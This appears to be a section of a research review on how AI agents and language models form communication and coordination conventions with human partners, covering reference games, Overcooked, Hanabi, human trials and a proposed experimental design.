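| How many options are there? | A few pictures | Up to 20 moves a turn with two players | Six actions, in a huge number of states |

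Listeners in reference games learn what words mean largely from feedback about the target. Suppose a listener thinks "niwa" is equally likely to mean the circle or the square, and speakers follow their own meaning nine times in ten. If he hears "niwa" and then sees that the target was the circle, the odds are 9 to 1 that it means the circle. If nobody shows him the target, and circles and squares come up equally often, he learns nothing, because he would hear "niwa" half the time under either meaning. He can still learn from clues in the situation. If they make him 80% sure that the target is the circle, hearing "niwa" makes the odds 2.8 to 1. An agent in Overcooked always has to rely on such clues, because the game never reveals its partner's goal. A cook who walks towards the dishes may want to plate a soup or may only be getting out of the way.

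The listener in a reference game never has to decide whether to wait, but an agent in Overcooked does. A cook who stands still may be letting the agent pass or may be undecided, and the agent loses cooking time while it finds out. Hanabi has fixed turns, but when a player discards instead of giving a hint, her partner may infer something from the missing hint.

The hardest difference to handle is that an action can be both a message and a move. Fukushima and Puphal's convention gap shows how much Hanabi players rely on such actions. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) built a small task around this problem in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. Two players have to copy a pattern of one red and one blue block on a two-by-two grid. The first player sees the pattern and moves only the red block. The second moves only the blue block and has to infer its correct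 position from the first player's actions. They alternate for six turns, and each correct block earns 10 points.

The first player could put the red block where the blue one belongs, then move it to its own place on her next turn. With a partner who knows this convention, the pair earns all 20 points. But if she puts the red block in its own place and leaves it there, that partner will wait for a cell that never becomes free. A partner who ignores the message and guesses among the three free cells at the end would earn the pair 13.3 points on average, if all patterns are equally likely.

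### How fast the hypotheses multiply

When there are few options, an agent can consider every hypothesis about its partner. In CHAI, a lexicon assigns one object to each word, so the number of possible lexicons is the number of objects raised to the power of the number of words. Two objects and four words allow 16 lexicons, but four tangrams and 20 words allow about 1.1 trillion.

The number of possible policies grows in the same way. If a partner can face ten situations and has one fixed choice among five actions in each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible policies. If her choice can also depend on the previous situation, there are 100 pairs of current and previous situations, and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ policies. Exact Bayesian inference requires a probability for each policy.

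A designer can shrink the problem by making assumptions about how a partner's choices are related.

| Assumption about the partner | Probabilities to keep | What one observed action teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the policies is possible | 9,765,625 | Depends on the prior |
| Her choices in the ten situations are unrelated | 50 | Something about that situation only |
| She belongs to one of three types | 3 | Something about all ten situations, if the types are right |

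The approach in the second row is easy to compute, but the agent learns slowly because it has to see the partner in every situation. It doesn't quite suit language either, since a listener can infer something about one word when a helpful speaker chooses another. With the approach in the third row, the agent learns quickly but can be badly wrong about a partner who fits none of the types. A recurrent policy doesn't need a list of hypotheses, but it still needs training partners whose habits are related in the right way.

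### Adapting a neural network to each partner

In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) point out that hierarchical Bayesian models don't scale well to natural language. They kept CHAI's two levels but replaced the lexicons with the weights of a neural network that captions photographs. The original weights, Θ, reflect the way many different people describe pictures, so they serve as the population-level belief. The adapted weights, θ, serve as the partner-specific belief.

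The network acts as the listener. After each round, it adjusts θ to increase

log P(u | o) + log P(o | u) − penalty

Here u is the partner's description and o is the target. The first term makes that description more probable for that picture. The second makes the picture more probable than the others on display, where

P(o | u) ∝ P(u | o)

The second term matters when the pictures are alike. Suppose all four show cats, and the network gives "fluffy cat" the same probability for each. Doubling that probability for all four would improve the first term, but the network would still pick the right cat only one time in four. To improve the second term, it has to learn what distinguishes the right cat from the other three.

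The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and adapted networks' captions for other photographs. It discourages the network from changing how it describes other things when one partner has an unusual name for a cat. The network also trains on earlier rounds and on phrases from the latest description. After "two men are sitting on a bench", for example, it also trains on "two men" and "a bench", which prepares it for a shorter description later.

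In the main experiment, 57 people each described four similar photographs six times. The network picked the right photograph 37% of the time at first and 93% at the end. When the researchers gave the same descriptions to the original network, its accuracy stayed slightly above the 25% expected by chance, so people had not simply found wording that suited it. However, this comparison used recorded descriptions, and people might have tried different ones with a listener that wasn't learning.

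After the network adapted to one set of pictures, its accuracy on unfamiliar sets fell by 10% without the penalty and by 2% with it.

This implements only half of CHAI. Θ never changes, so the network starts afresh with each partner, however many it has had before. It also must be given the target after every round, which would not be possible in most other tasks.

### Separating the task from the partner

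The block-placing task comes from research on a different kind of division. A basketball player who joins a new team doesn't have to relearn dribbling, only the team's signals. Shih and colleagues gave their agent one module for the task and one for each partner k, and combined them as follows:

π_k(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · p_k(a | z)

g is the task module's probability for action a in state s. It also produces a summary of the state, z, from which the partner module p_k calculates its own probabilities. To prevent the task module from learning one partner's habits, training penalises the difference

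D(s) = Σ |g(a | s) − average over partners of π_k(a | s)|

where the sum runs over the actions. If every partner calls for the same response in some state, the task module learns that response. If half the partners call for left and half for right, it gives each a probability of one half and leaves the choice to the partner module.

When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the task module and adds a fresh partner module. Suppose only one action is sensible in eight of the ten situations, and two are sensible in each of the other two. The agent then has to distinguish between only four of the 9,765,625 policies.

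Shih and colleagues prove that the average keeps all the information about how best responses vary across partners, provided the agent responds to each partner action with a single fixed action. But this holds for one state at a time, and they assume that a partner's choices in different states are independent. If half of people pass on the left and half on the right at each of two doorways, the averages are the same whether each person keeps to one side or chooses separately at each doorway. Someone who saw a stranger keep right at the first doorway would expect her to do so at the second, but an agent couldn't infer this from the averages.

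The modules can also be recombined for a familiar partner and a new task. To test whether people carry conventions over to new tasks, the researchers asked 23 pairs to choose among four options without communicating. A pair scored if both people chose the same good option, and each saw the other's choice afterwards. Pairs had five tries at each of three problems, then moved on to three new ones. On their first try at a new problem, pairs coordinated much better when its two good options were the same as in an old problem than when they were different.

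In simulations, agents trained with the penalty generally adapted better to new partners than agents with modules but no penalty or agents with a single policy for all partners. The tasks were a version of the choice game, the block-placing task and Hanabi with only one colour. The agent always received the identity of its partner and task, so it didn't have to detect a change in either.

### Giving names to larger structures

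Some conventions change what counts as a single action. A trainee cook may need to hear "melt 30g butter in the small pan, then stir in 30g of flour", while an experienced one only needs to hear "make a roux". *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and reports an experiment in which 49 pairs of participants built block towers together online. The architect saw two towers side by side and typed instructions for the builder, who placed the eight blocks. The towers came from a set of three, and each pair of participants went through the three possible combinations four times.

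Builders were accurate from the start, with roughly one block out of place, and improved further. The instructions for each scene got about 11 words shorter with each repetition. People used words such as "block" and "horizontal" less often, and instead used names for whole towers, such as "C shape". The words that different pairs used also diverged, as one would expect if each pair formed its own conventions.

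The researchers' model starts with a library of basic commands, such as placing a horizontal block or moving to the left. It can add a sequence of commands to the library as a single new command. The probability of an enlarged library is proportional to

exp(−w · number of commands in the library) · exp(−total length of the towers seen so far, written with that library)

Suppose building a tower takes seven basic commands. A new command for the whole tower saves six commands each time the tower appears, but adding it carries a one-time penalty of w. The new command is worth adding after one appearance if w = 3.2, and after two if w = 9.6.

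The architect must then decide whether to use the new command, which the builder may not understand. As in CHAI, she weighs the chance of being understood against the length of the message. Simulated architects that gave too much weight to length switched to tower names early and caused more mistakes. Those that gave it no weight kept describing individual blocks. An intermediate weight roughly matched people's behaviour.

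The model almost always named parts of towers before naming whole ones, but people rarely named parts. The model also assumes that architect and builder discover the same structures at the same rate. *PACE* (2024) makes fewer such assumptions. Its artificial architects and builders start with a small language, and when an architect introduces a new expression, the pair must spend time learning it before it saves them any effort.

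This is a step towards tasks like cooking, because the builder carries out a sequence of actions and each block she places shows the architect what she has understood. But the architect's messages still don't move any blocks, and both players see how the result differs from the target.

### When messages get longer

Researchers often use shorter messages as a sign that a convention has formed. This works in a reference game because each message only has to identify one object. *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) studies CerealBar, a game in which a message can do more than that. A leader and a follower move around a landscape to collect matching sets of cards. The leader sees the whole landscape and writes the instructions, while the follower sees only what is ahead but can take more steps per turn.

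They analysed 795 games that a community of online workers had played over four months, and divided the games into ten groups by date.

| | Earliest games | Latest games |
|---|---|---|
| Sets collected per game | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Words per instruction | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Different words in use | 752 | 1,070 |
| Instructions per card selected or deselected | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Words per card selected or deselected | 9.9 | 10.7 |

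Leaders wrote longer instructions as the players improved, because they could trust followers with several tasks at once. They might tell a follower to pick up one card, turn around and then get another, so they needed fewer instructions per card. The number of words per card first rose to 11.8 and then fell to 10.7. Effenberger and colleagues compare this fall to the shortening in reference games, but leaders still used more words per card at the end than at the beginning.

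The community also developed hardly any private vocabulary, probably because the cards and landmarks already had familiar names. Players gained practice and the community changed over the four months, so we can't separate the effect of shared expectations from that of skill in these records. But the records do show that an agent shouldn't treat brevity as the goal, because an agent that always shortened its instructions would miss chances to give an experienced partner more to do.

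### Conventions in real time

When people can watch each other move, they may not need a convention. Pedestrians in a busy market avoid collisions without any rule about who goes where, whereas drivers keep to one side. To find out what makes the difference, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, gave pairs of people a game about two former lovers who want to avoid each other at the town's two coffee shops. If the players go to different shops, the one at the better shop earns more. If they meet, neither earns anything.

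The researchers recruited 284 pairs and analysed 223 after exclusions. Each pair played 50 or 60 rounds, moving their characters towards two targets on a screen. Some pairs had to choose a target before moving and couldn't change it, while others could change direction at any time. The targets paid 1 and 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 1 and 4 cents in the high-stakes version.

| | Share of possible earnings | Fairness (1 = equal) | Unpredictability |
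|---|---|---|---|
| Choose first, low stakes | about 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Choose first, high stakes | about 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Real time, low stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Real time, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Fairness compares how often each player got the better target. Unpredictability measures how surprising each round is, given the round before, so it is low when a pair has a stable convention. Under such a convention, the players could take turns at the better target, or one could always go up and the other down while the better target moves at random.

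Even pairs who had to choose before seeing each other move did much better than chance. If both players randomised using the probabilities given by game theory, they would avoid each other in 44% of low-stakes rounds and 32% of high-stakes rounds. Seeing each other move helped further, whatever the stakes. The low-stakes and high-stakes groups who could do so earned the same but coordinated differently. Low-stakes pairs often coordinated during the round. High-stakes pairs fought longer over the better target at first, then settled into the most stable conventions of any group.

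Visibility also seems to affect whether a convention lasts. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, pairs played one session with visual access and one without. All 10 pairs who formed a convention without visual access still had a convention after gaining it. Of the 9 pairs who formed one with visual access, 3 had no convention after losing it. These numbers are small but fit the idea that people who can react to each other rely less on remembering what they did before.

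A kitchen robot could prevent many collisions by moving so that people can tell where it is going and by reacting to their movements. It would need a convention mainly where reacting is too slow or a mistake would be serious, such as when someone is carrying hot soup. A convention model that ignores what happens within a round would miss this choice between reacting and relying on a convention.

### Do language models form conventions?

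Language models might be expected to pick up conventions easily, because they learn from text in which people do so all the time and the earlier part of a conversation normally stays in their input. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models of that period that could process images, using sets of four similar pictures, each of which came up six times.

As speakers, none of the models became more efficient unprompted. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions in later rounds, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated themselves. When told to shorten their messages each time, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did so, but they kept introducing new words, so the listener could not rely on what earlier messages had meant. They behaved like people only when the prompt also told them to reuse their earlier words and stick with the final version, which more or less described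 the process of forming a convention.

The models did better as listeners. When the researchers showed the pictures only once, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% accuracy by the last round. But each picture kept the same label throughout, so a model could succeed by matching words to labels without using the pictures. When the pictures appeared in a new order each time, GPT-4 rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%, which could be chance.

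Hua and Artzi suggest that the models lacked an incentive to be brief because, unlike people, they aren't affected by the effort of communicating. Researchers have since added an incentive through preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their training pairs from 2,000 television scripts. A program found places where a character mentioned something again in fewer words. The models learned to prefer the short form for the later mention and the long form for the first, so that they wouldn't begin with a label nobody could understand. In a reference game that used the names of everyday items instead of pictures, the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26%. The listener, another language model, also became more accurate.

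In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to form conventions without examples of people doing so. Two copies of the model played reference games, with four attempted descriptions of each target. The speaker learned to prefer the shortest description that the listener understood over any that were longer or had failed. If the attempts have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words and only the 4-word one fails, the speaker learns to prefer the 7-word one. A few rounds later, the listener may understand the 4-word description because it has seen the earlier rounds, and the speaker then learns to prefer that one. The training never explicitly rewards a message for being shorter than the previous one.

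The trained speakers then played 20 rounds with human listeners. With photographs, messages became 41% shorter over the game and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to these speakers than to untrained ones. Speakers had to be trained for both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate but wordier, and its messages grew by 7% over the game. One trained only for brevity was harder to understand.

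So a model can learn to form conventions with a partner if its training encourages it. These studies don't show whether it would treat a new partner differently, because the listener stayed the same throughout each game. The television scripts teach a model to use short forms for things mentioned earlier in the conversation, but the current listener may not have heard about those things. If a newcomer joined halfway through, the model might keep using labels that only the previous listener understood. People in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study went back to longer descriptions with a new partner.

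### Sharing without exact inference

CHAI's way of dividing knowledge between a community and its members can work in larger tasks even though its calculations can't. In simple cases, an agent can get the same estimate without keeping a probability for every hypothesis. Take the robot that has watched a cook plate n dishes in an average of ȳ seconds, where m is the average for all cooks. It can look for the personal average θ that minimises

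n · (θ − ȳ)² ÷ S + (θ − m)² ÷ T

As before, S is the variance within a cook's behaviour and T is the variance between cooks. The first term penalises a poor fit with this cook, and the second penalises moving away from what is normal. The result is exactly the Bayesian estimate from the previous section. The captioning network follows the same principle, but its penalty applies to its captions instead of a single number.

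This shortcut produces a best guess but doesn't measure how uncertain that guess is. This matters because uncertainty leads CHAI's speaker to use two words instead of one, and should make a player in Lewis's game choose the safe option. One remedy is to train several networks and see how much they disagree, though this multiplies the computation required.

Updating the population-level belief also has a cheap approximation. Hawkins and colleagues suggest meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts the shared starting point in the light of how the network adapted to each partner. A simple version would be

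new Θ = Θ + ε · (θ_k − Θ)

With a small ε, each partner moves the starting point slightly towards the weights that suited them, so habits that many partners share add up and individual quirks largely cancel out. The researchers note that the strong penalty protecting general knowledge can also prevent a useful convention from spreading to similar pictures or partners.

The designer still has to decide what partners have in common, and a poor choice of training partners can lead the agent to treat a convention as a rule of the task. If everyone in training happens to pass on the left, Shih and colleagues' task module will learn to pass on the left. The agent will then do so with every new partner, including those who pass on the right.

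## What trials with people show

Success with simulated partners doesn't guarantee success with people, so researchers have tested many of the agents described above in human trials. Most of these trials compare a new agent with a few others, and participants spend only a few minutes with each one.

### Two trials in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, and knew nothing about either. Some shuffles of the deck make a good score impossible, so the researchers used each shuffle twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

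| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games lost on lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The agents tied on the other two decks. A result this lopsided would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), even in such a small trial.

The averages include points from games in which the pair lost all three lives. If those games had scored 0, as they do in the AH2AC2 benchmark, the Other-Play agent would have averaged at most 13.75 and the self-play agent at most 3.75.

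Beating a self-play agent is also a fairly weak test. Hu and colleagues mention that an earlier hand-coded agent, designed to play well with people, had averaged about 15 points with them. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with a rule-based program called SmartBot, without telling people which was which. There was no statistically significant difference in score, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every rating and generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively.

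### Trials in the kitchen

The early Overcooked trials compared new training methods with self-play. Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained with a model that imitates human play did better with people than agents trained without human data, though its advantage was smaller than when its partner was such a model. In the trial by Strouse and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher with people than earlier methods, and people preferred it. GAMMA and Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) also compared well with rival methods in their designers' tests with people.

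Three newer trials are easier to compare in detail. Two used a harder kitchen game with two burrito recipes. One of the rival agents, GOAT, is a version of GAMMA that trains mostly with partners that work well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent.

| Agent tested | People | Rivals | Time with each agent | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 119 | GAMMA, single best response | One game of four minutes | Higher than both rivals | Higher than the best response for fluency and trust |
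| State-Blocked Coordination | 40 | Six methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and CEC | Five games of one minute, each in a different kitchen | Highest in all five kitchens | Highest for coordination |
| PIP | 66 | GAMMA, GOAT | One game of two minutes | 476, compared with 356 for GAMMA and 370 for GOAT | Highest in all six categories |

In the trial reported in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, each person played with the three agents in random order, in only one of three kitchens. The researchers slowed the agents down because people take three or four actions a second and the agents could take ten. Without this limit, an agent might have scored well just by being quick.

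They also excluded inactive players and the survey answers of people who failed an attention check. If they used the standard form of the statistical test they name, their reported figures correspond to 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings. That leaves fewer than 30 people per kitchen, so the trial gives better evidence about the average across kitchens than about any one kitchen.

Kang and colleagues hid each agent's identity and varied the order of the agents. They counted collisions, in which the player and the agent blocked each other's way. State-Blocked Coordination had the fewest collisions per delivery, which suggests that its higher scores came at least partly from better coordination.

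GAMMA won its own trial but lost in all three of these. Newer methods may be better, but researchers also know their own method best and have more reason to tune it. The trial by Siu and colleagues is unusual because neither agent was the researchers' own new method.

### Does cross-play predict results with people?

Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as a proxy for playing with people, reasoning that an agent that can't coordinate with other runs of its own training method is unlikely to coordinate with anyone else. Their trial suggests it is much less safe to infer that an agent that does coordinate with those runs will also coordinate with people. The self-play agent they tested averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seeds, but 9.15 with people.

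The Other-Play agents averaged 22.07 in a harder cross-play test that also varied the network design. Of the two agents, the one that scored higher in cross-play also scored higher with people, but its lead grew from about one point to 6.6.

More variety in cross-play might make it a better guide, but varying coding details as well as seeds made hardly any difference in Wolski and colleagues' test. Agents that share a training method can still share habits that no person would expect. In the extreme case of a rule-based program, all copies are identical, so its cross-play score equals its self-play score whether or not people can follow its rules.

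Tests with partners from outside the training method avoid this problem, and the method that did best in them has mostly also done best with people. State-Blocked Coordination came first with agents trained by other methods, with agents trained to imitate human players, and with people. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, a 2022 study of agents that adapt to their partners, the policy that adapted best of five to recorded and fixed partners in Overcooked also scored highest after adapting to people.

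Yang and colleagues found the same order with people as with artificial partners in three of their four kitchens: PIP first, then GOAT, then GAMMA. However, the size of PIP's lead over GAMMA was hard to predict. It ranged from 28% to 159% across kitchens with artificial partners, and was 34% with people.

Agreement between rankings of so few agents is also weak evidence. Three agents can finish in six orders, so two unrelated rankings will match one time in six. With the four agents that Simmons and colleagues plan to compare, the chance falls to one in 24. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a trial in which their agent wins in simulation but loses with people, so the published trials probably make the agreement look better than it is.

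Together, the results support using cross-play to reject agents that plainly can't work with strangers, but they give little reason to trust it when two agents' scores are close.

### Do people prefer the partner they score best with?

In most of the kitchen trials, people liked the highest-scoring agent best. In the PIP trial, 66 participants played with all three agents; 48 ranked PIP first, 10 chose GAMMA and 8 chose GOAT. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

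| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 3.68 | 3.26 | 5.01 |
| Predictability | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Adaptability | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Role complementarity | 3.09 | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Subjective experience | 3.33 | 3.13 | 5.02 |
| Overall | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

GOAT scored slightly more points than GAMMA when playing with people but received lower ratings in every category. Yang and colleagues did not test the difference between these two agents, so it may be due to chance. The TALENTS agent scored significantly higher than GAMMA in its trial, but the researchers report significant advantages in fluency and trust only over the single best response.

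The ratings are less informative about why people liked an agent. PIP's lead over GAMMA is between 1.3 and 1.8 points in every category, as one would expect if people formed a general impression and applied it to every question. The current score was also on the screen during play, so a person who saw it rising may have rated the agent as adaptable without noticing it adapt.

SmartBot and the Other-Play agent had similar scores, so something else must have decided which one people preferred. SmartBot's rule-based play may have been easier to understand. People who can't tell why a partner gave a hint have reason to distrust it, even if the game ends well. The trials are consistent with people preferring the higher-scoring agent when the difference is large and weighing other qualities when scores are close, but nobody has varied score and those qualities separately.

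Average ratings can also hide differences between people. More than a quarter of the participants ranked PIP second or third. They may have happened to score better with another agent or wanted something other than points. Comparing each person's favourite agent with that person's own scores would help distinguish these explanations.

### Which part of the agent made the difference?

CHAI suggests three features an agent might borrow from people: a prior learned from earlier partners, an explicit measure of uncertainty, and a speed of adaptation that suits the community. No trial described here changes one of these features while keeping the rest of the agent the same.

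Carroll and colleagues came closest to testing a learned prior. They compared agents that used similar training algorithms but learned with different partners, so their trial shows that human data can help. But the agent trained on human data practiced with a single model that imitated a blend of people's play, which gave it little opportunity to learn how people differ. It also couldn't revise its expectations from one person to the next.

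PIP has an explicit measure of uncertainty, and its beliefs raised its scores with artificial partners. In the trial with people, Yang and colleagues compared only the complete agent with GAMMA and GOAT. PIP also had better training partners than those two agents, so the trial can't show how much of its 120-point lead over GAMMA came from its beliefs. Testing a version trained from the start with the same partners but without beliefs would have answered this. Switching off the beliefs in a finished agent would be a less fair comparison, because its action network has learned to rely on them.

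TALENTS can adjust when its partner changes in the middle of a game, but its human trial didn't include such a change. The trial also can't separate the effect of this ability from the effects of using partner types or of how the agent trained. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, all five policies adapted to the person, so the comparison is more relevant to adaptation. But a policy could also score higher after adapting because it started out better. Measuring adaptation would require each policy's score with the same person before and after it adapted.

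Longer contact makes adaptation easier to see, though it is still hard to tell who is adapting. *CooT* (2025) tested a transformer, a kind of neural network, that adjusts to a partner using the record of their play together, without further training. Thirty-six people played 32 rounds, in four blocks, with CooT, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, MEP and a behavioural clone. Half of them chose CooT as their favourite, twice the share expected from random choice.

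Participants often remarked that CooT coordinated better as the rounds went on. But people also get used to an agent over several rounds, even one that never changes. It would be better evidence if scores rose faster with CooT than with the agents that can't learn from earlier rounds.

### People who are learning the game

Most participants are learning the task while they learn about their partner. Before the PIP trial, people completed an 18-step guided tutorial, which included how to put out a fire, and then practised freely for a minute. They played for only two minutes with each agent. Some of what looks like poor coordination in such a short game may happen because people are still learning the task, including where to find ingredients such as rice.

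Having people play with the agents in a random order spreads the effect of practice evenly among the agents, but doesn't remove it. Kang and colleagues attribute the lower scores with people partly to differences in how much experience those people had with Overcooked. An agent that works well with beginners may be a poor partner for someone who has played for a month, because experienced players have habits of their own.

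Randomizing the order of the agents also doesn't stop people from carrying over what they learn about agents in general. If people use partial pooling, their experience with the first agent will change what they expect of the second. Someone who has just played with an agent that never gives way may start the next game by stepping aside. In a session with three agents, only the first plays with a person whose expectations haven't been shaped by an earlier agent in the session.

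Small samples make modest differences hard to detect. The standard errors in the PIP trial imply that people's scores with the same agent had a standard deviation of about 165 points. If a person's scores with two agents have a correlation of 0.5, a trial needs about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 40-point difference, and more than 500 for a 20-point difference. The PIP trial was easily large enough to detect PIP's lead but not to rank GAMMA and GOAT.

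The choice of people and kitchens limits how far the results apply to other settings. Online recruits and members of a board game club are used to games, and a game has few consequences. Several of the trials used only one to three kitchens, and an agent's advantage can change a great deal from one kitchen to another. None of the trials followed an agent and a person over days, long enough for shared habits to settle.

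### A trial with two communities

To test the lessons from CHAI, researchers would have to give an agent a series of human partners, much as Hawkins and colleagues gave each person a series of partners. The following design uses invented numbers and a ring-shaped kitchen, where both cooks must walk in the same direction to avoid colliding.

1. **Create two communities.** People in the first practise walking clockwise, and people in the second practise walking anticlockwise. They continue until their scores level off, so that they are no longer learning the game when they meet the agent.
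2. **Give the agent a series of partners.** It plays five rounds with each of eight people from the first community, then with each of eight people from the second. Nobody tells it that the community has changed.
3. **Add a control group.** In half of the series, all 16 partners come from the first community. A drop after the eighth partner that appears only in the other half must come from the change of convention.
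4. **Compare versions of one agent.** All versions have the same network, training partners and information. They differ only in what they remember and how they use it.

The table shows each version's estimate of the chance that its partner will walk clockwise. The estimates assume that the agent starts with no preference, predicts that people will follow their own convention nine times in ten, and has identified each partner's convention by the end of their five rounds. In the last row, each partner counts 0.8 times as much as the next.

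| Version | Eighth partner, at the start | Ninth partner, at the start | Ninth partner, after one surprise | Tenth partner, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Complete pooling | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Partial pooling | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Partial pooling with a discount | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

A learned prior should improve the agent's first round with the eighth partner but worsen its first round with the ninth. With partial pooling and no discount, the agent is still undecided after meeting eight people from the second community, while with a discount it favours the new convention after three.

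The researchers would need to analyse the first round separately. In the first round with the eighth partner, an agent that has learned the convention succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 50% for one that guesses. This adds only 0.4 successes per partner over five rounds, so the researchers could easily miss it in a total score.

Two further comparisons would test the other features. The researchers could test explicit uncertainty by adding a version of the agent that has the same beliefs but treats the more likely direction as certain. They would also make some collisions harmful, for example when somebody is carrying hot soup, and let the agent wait. The two versions should differ mainly in those rounds. The researchers could test the speed of adaptation by changing how consistent the agent expects people to be. An agent that expects people to follow their own convention only six times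 in ten would still be 86% sure of clockwise after the ninth partner surprised it once, while the partial-pooling version in the table would be 50% sure.

People will adapt too, so an agent that never changes direction may succeed because its partner gives way. The researchers should therefore record which player switched after each collision. Each person should meet only one version of the agent in the main trial, so that habits learned with one version don't affect the results for another. Afterwards, each person could play with a second version and say which they preferred.

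Such a trial would need many people because the 16 partners in a series share one agent, so each series counts as a single test of what the agent learns about a community. Running ten series with a change and ten without for each of three versions would take 960 people. Using four partners from each community instead of eight would reduce that to 480, and partial pooling would still bring the agent's belief to 0.83 before the change.
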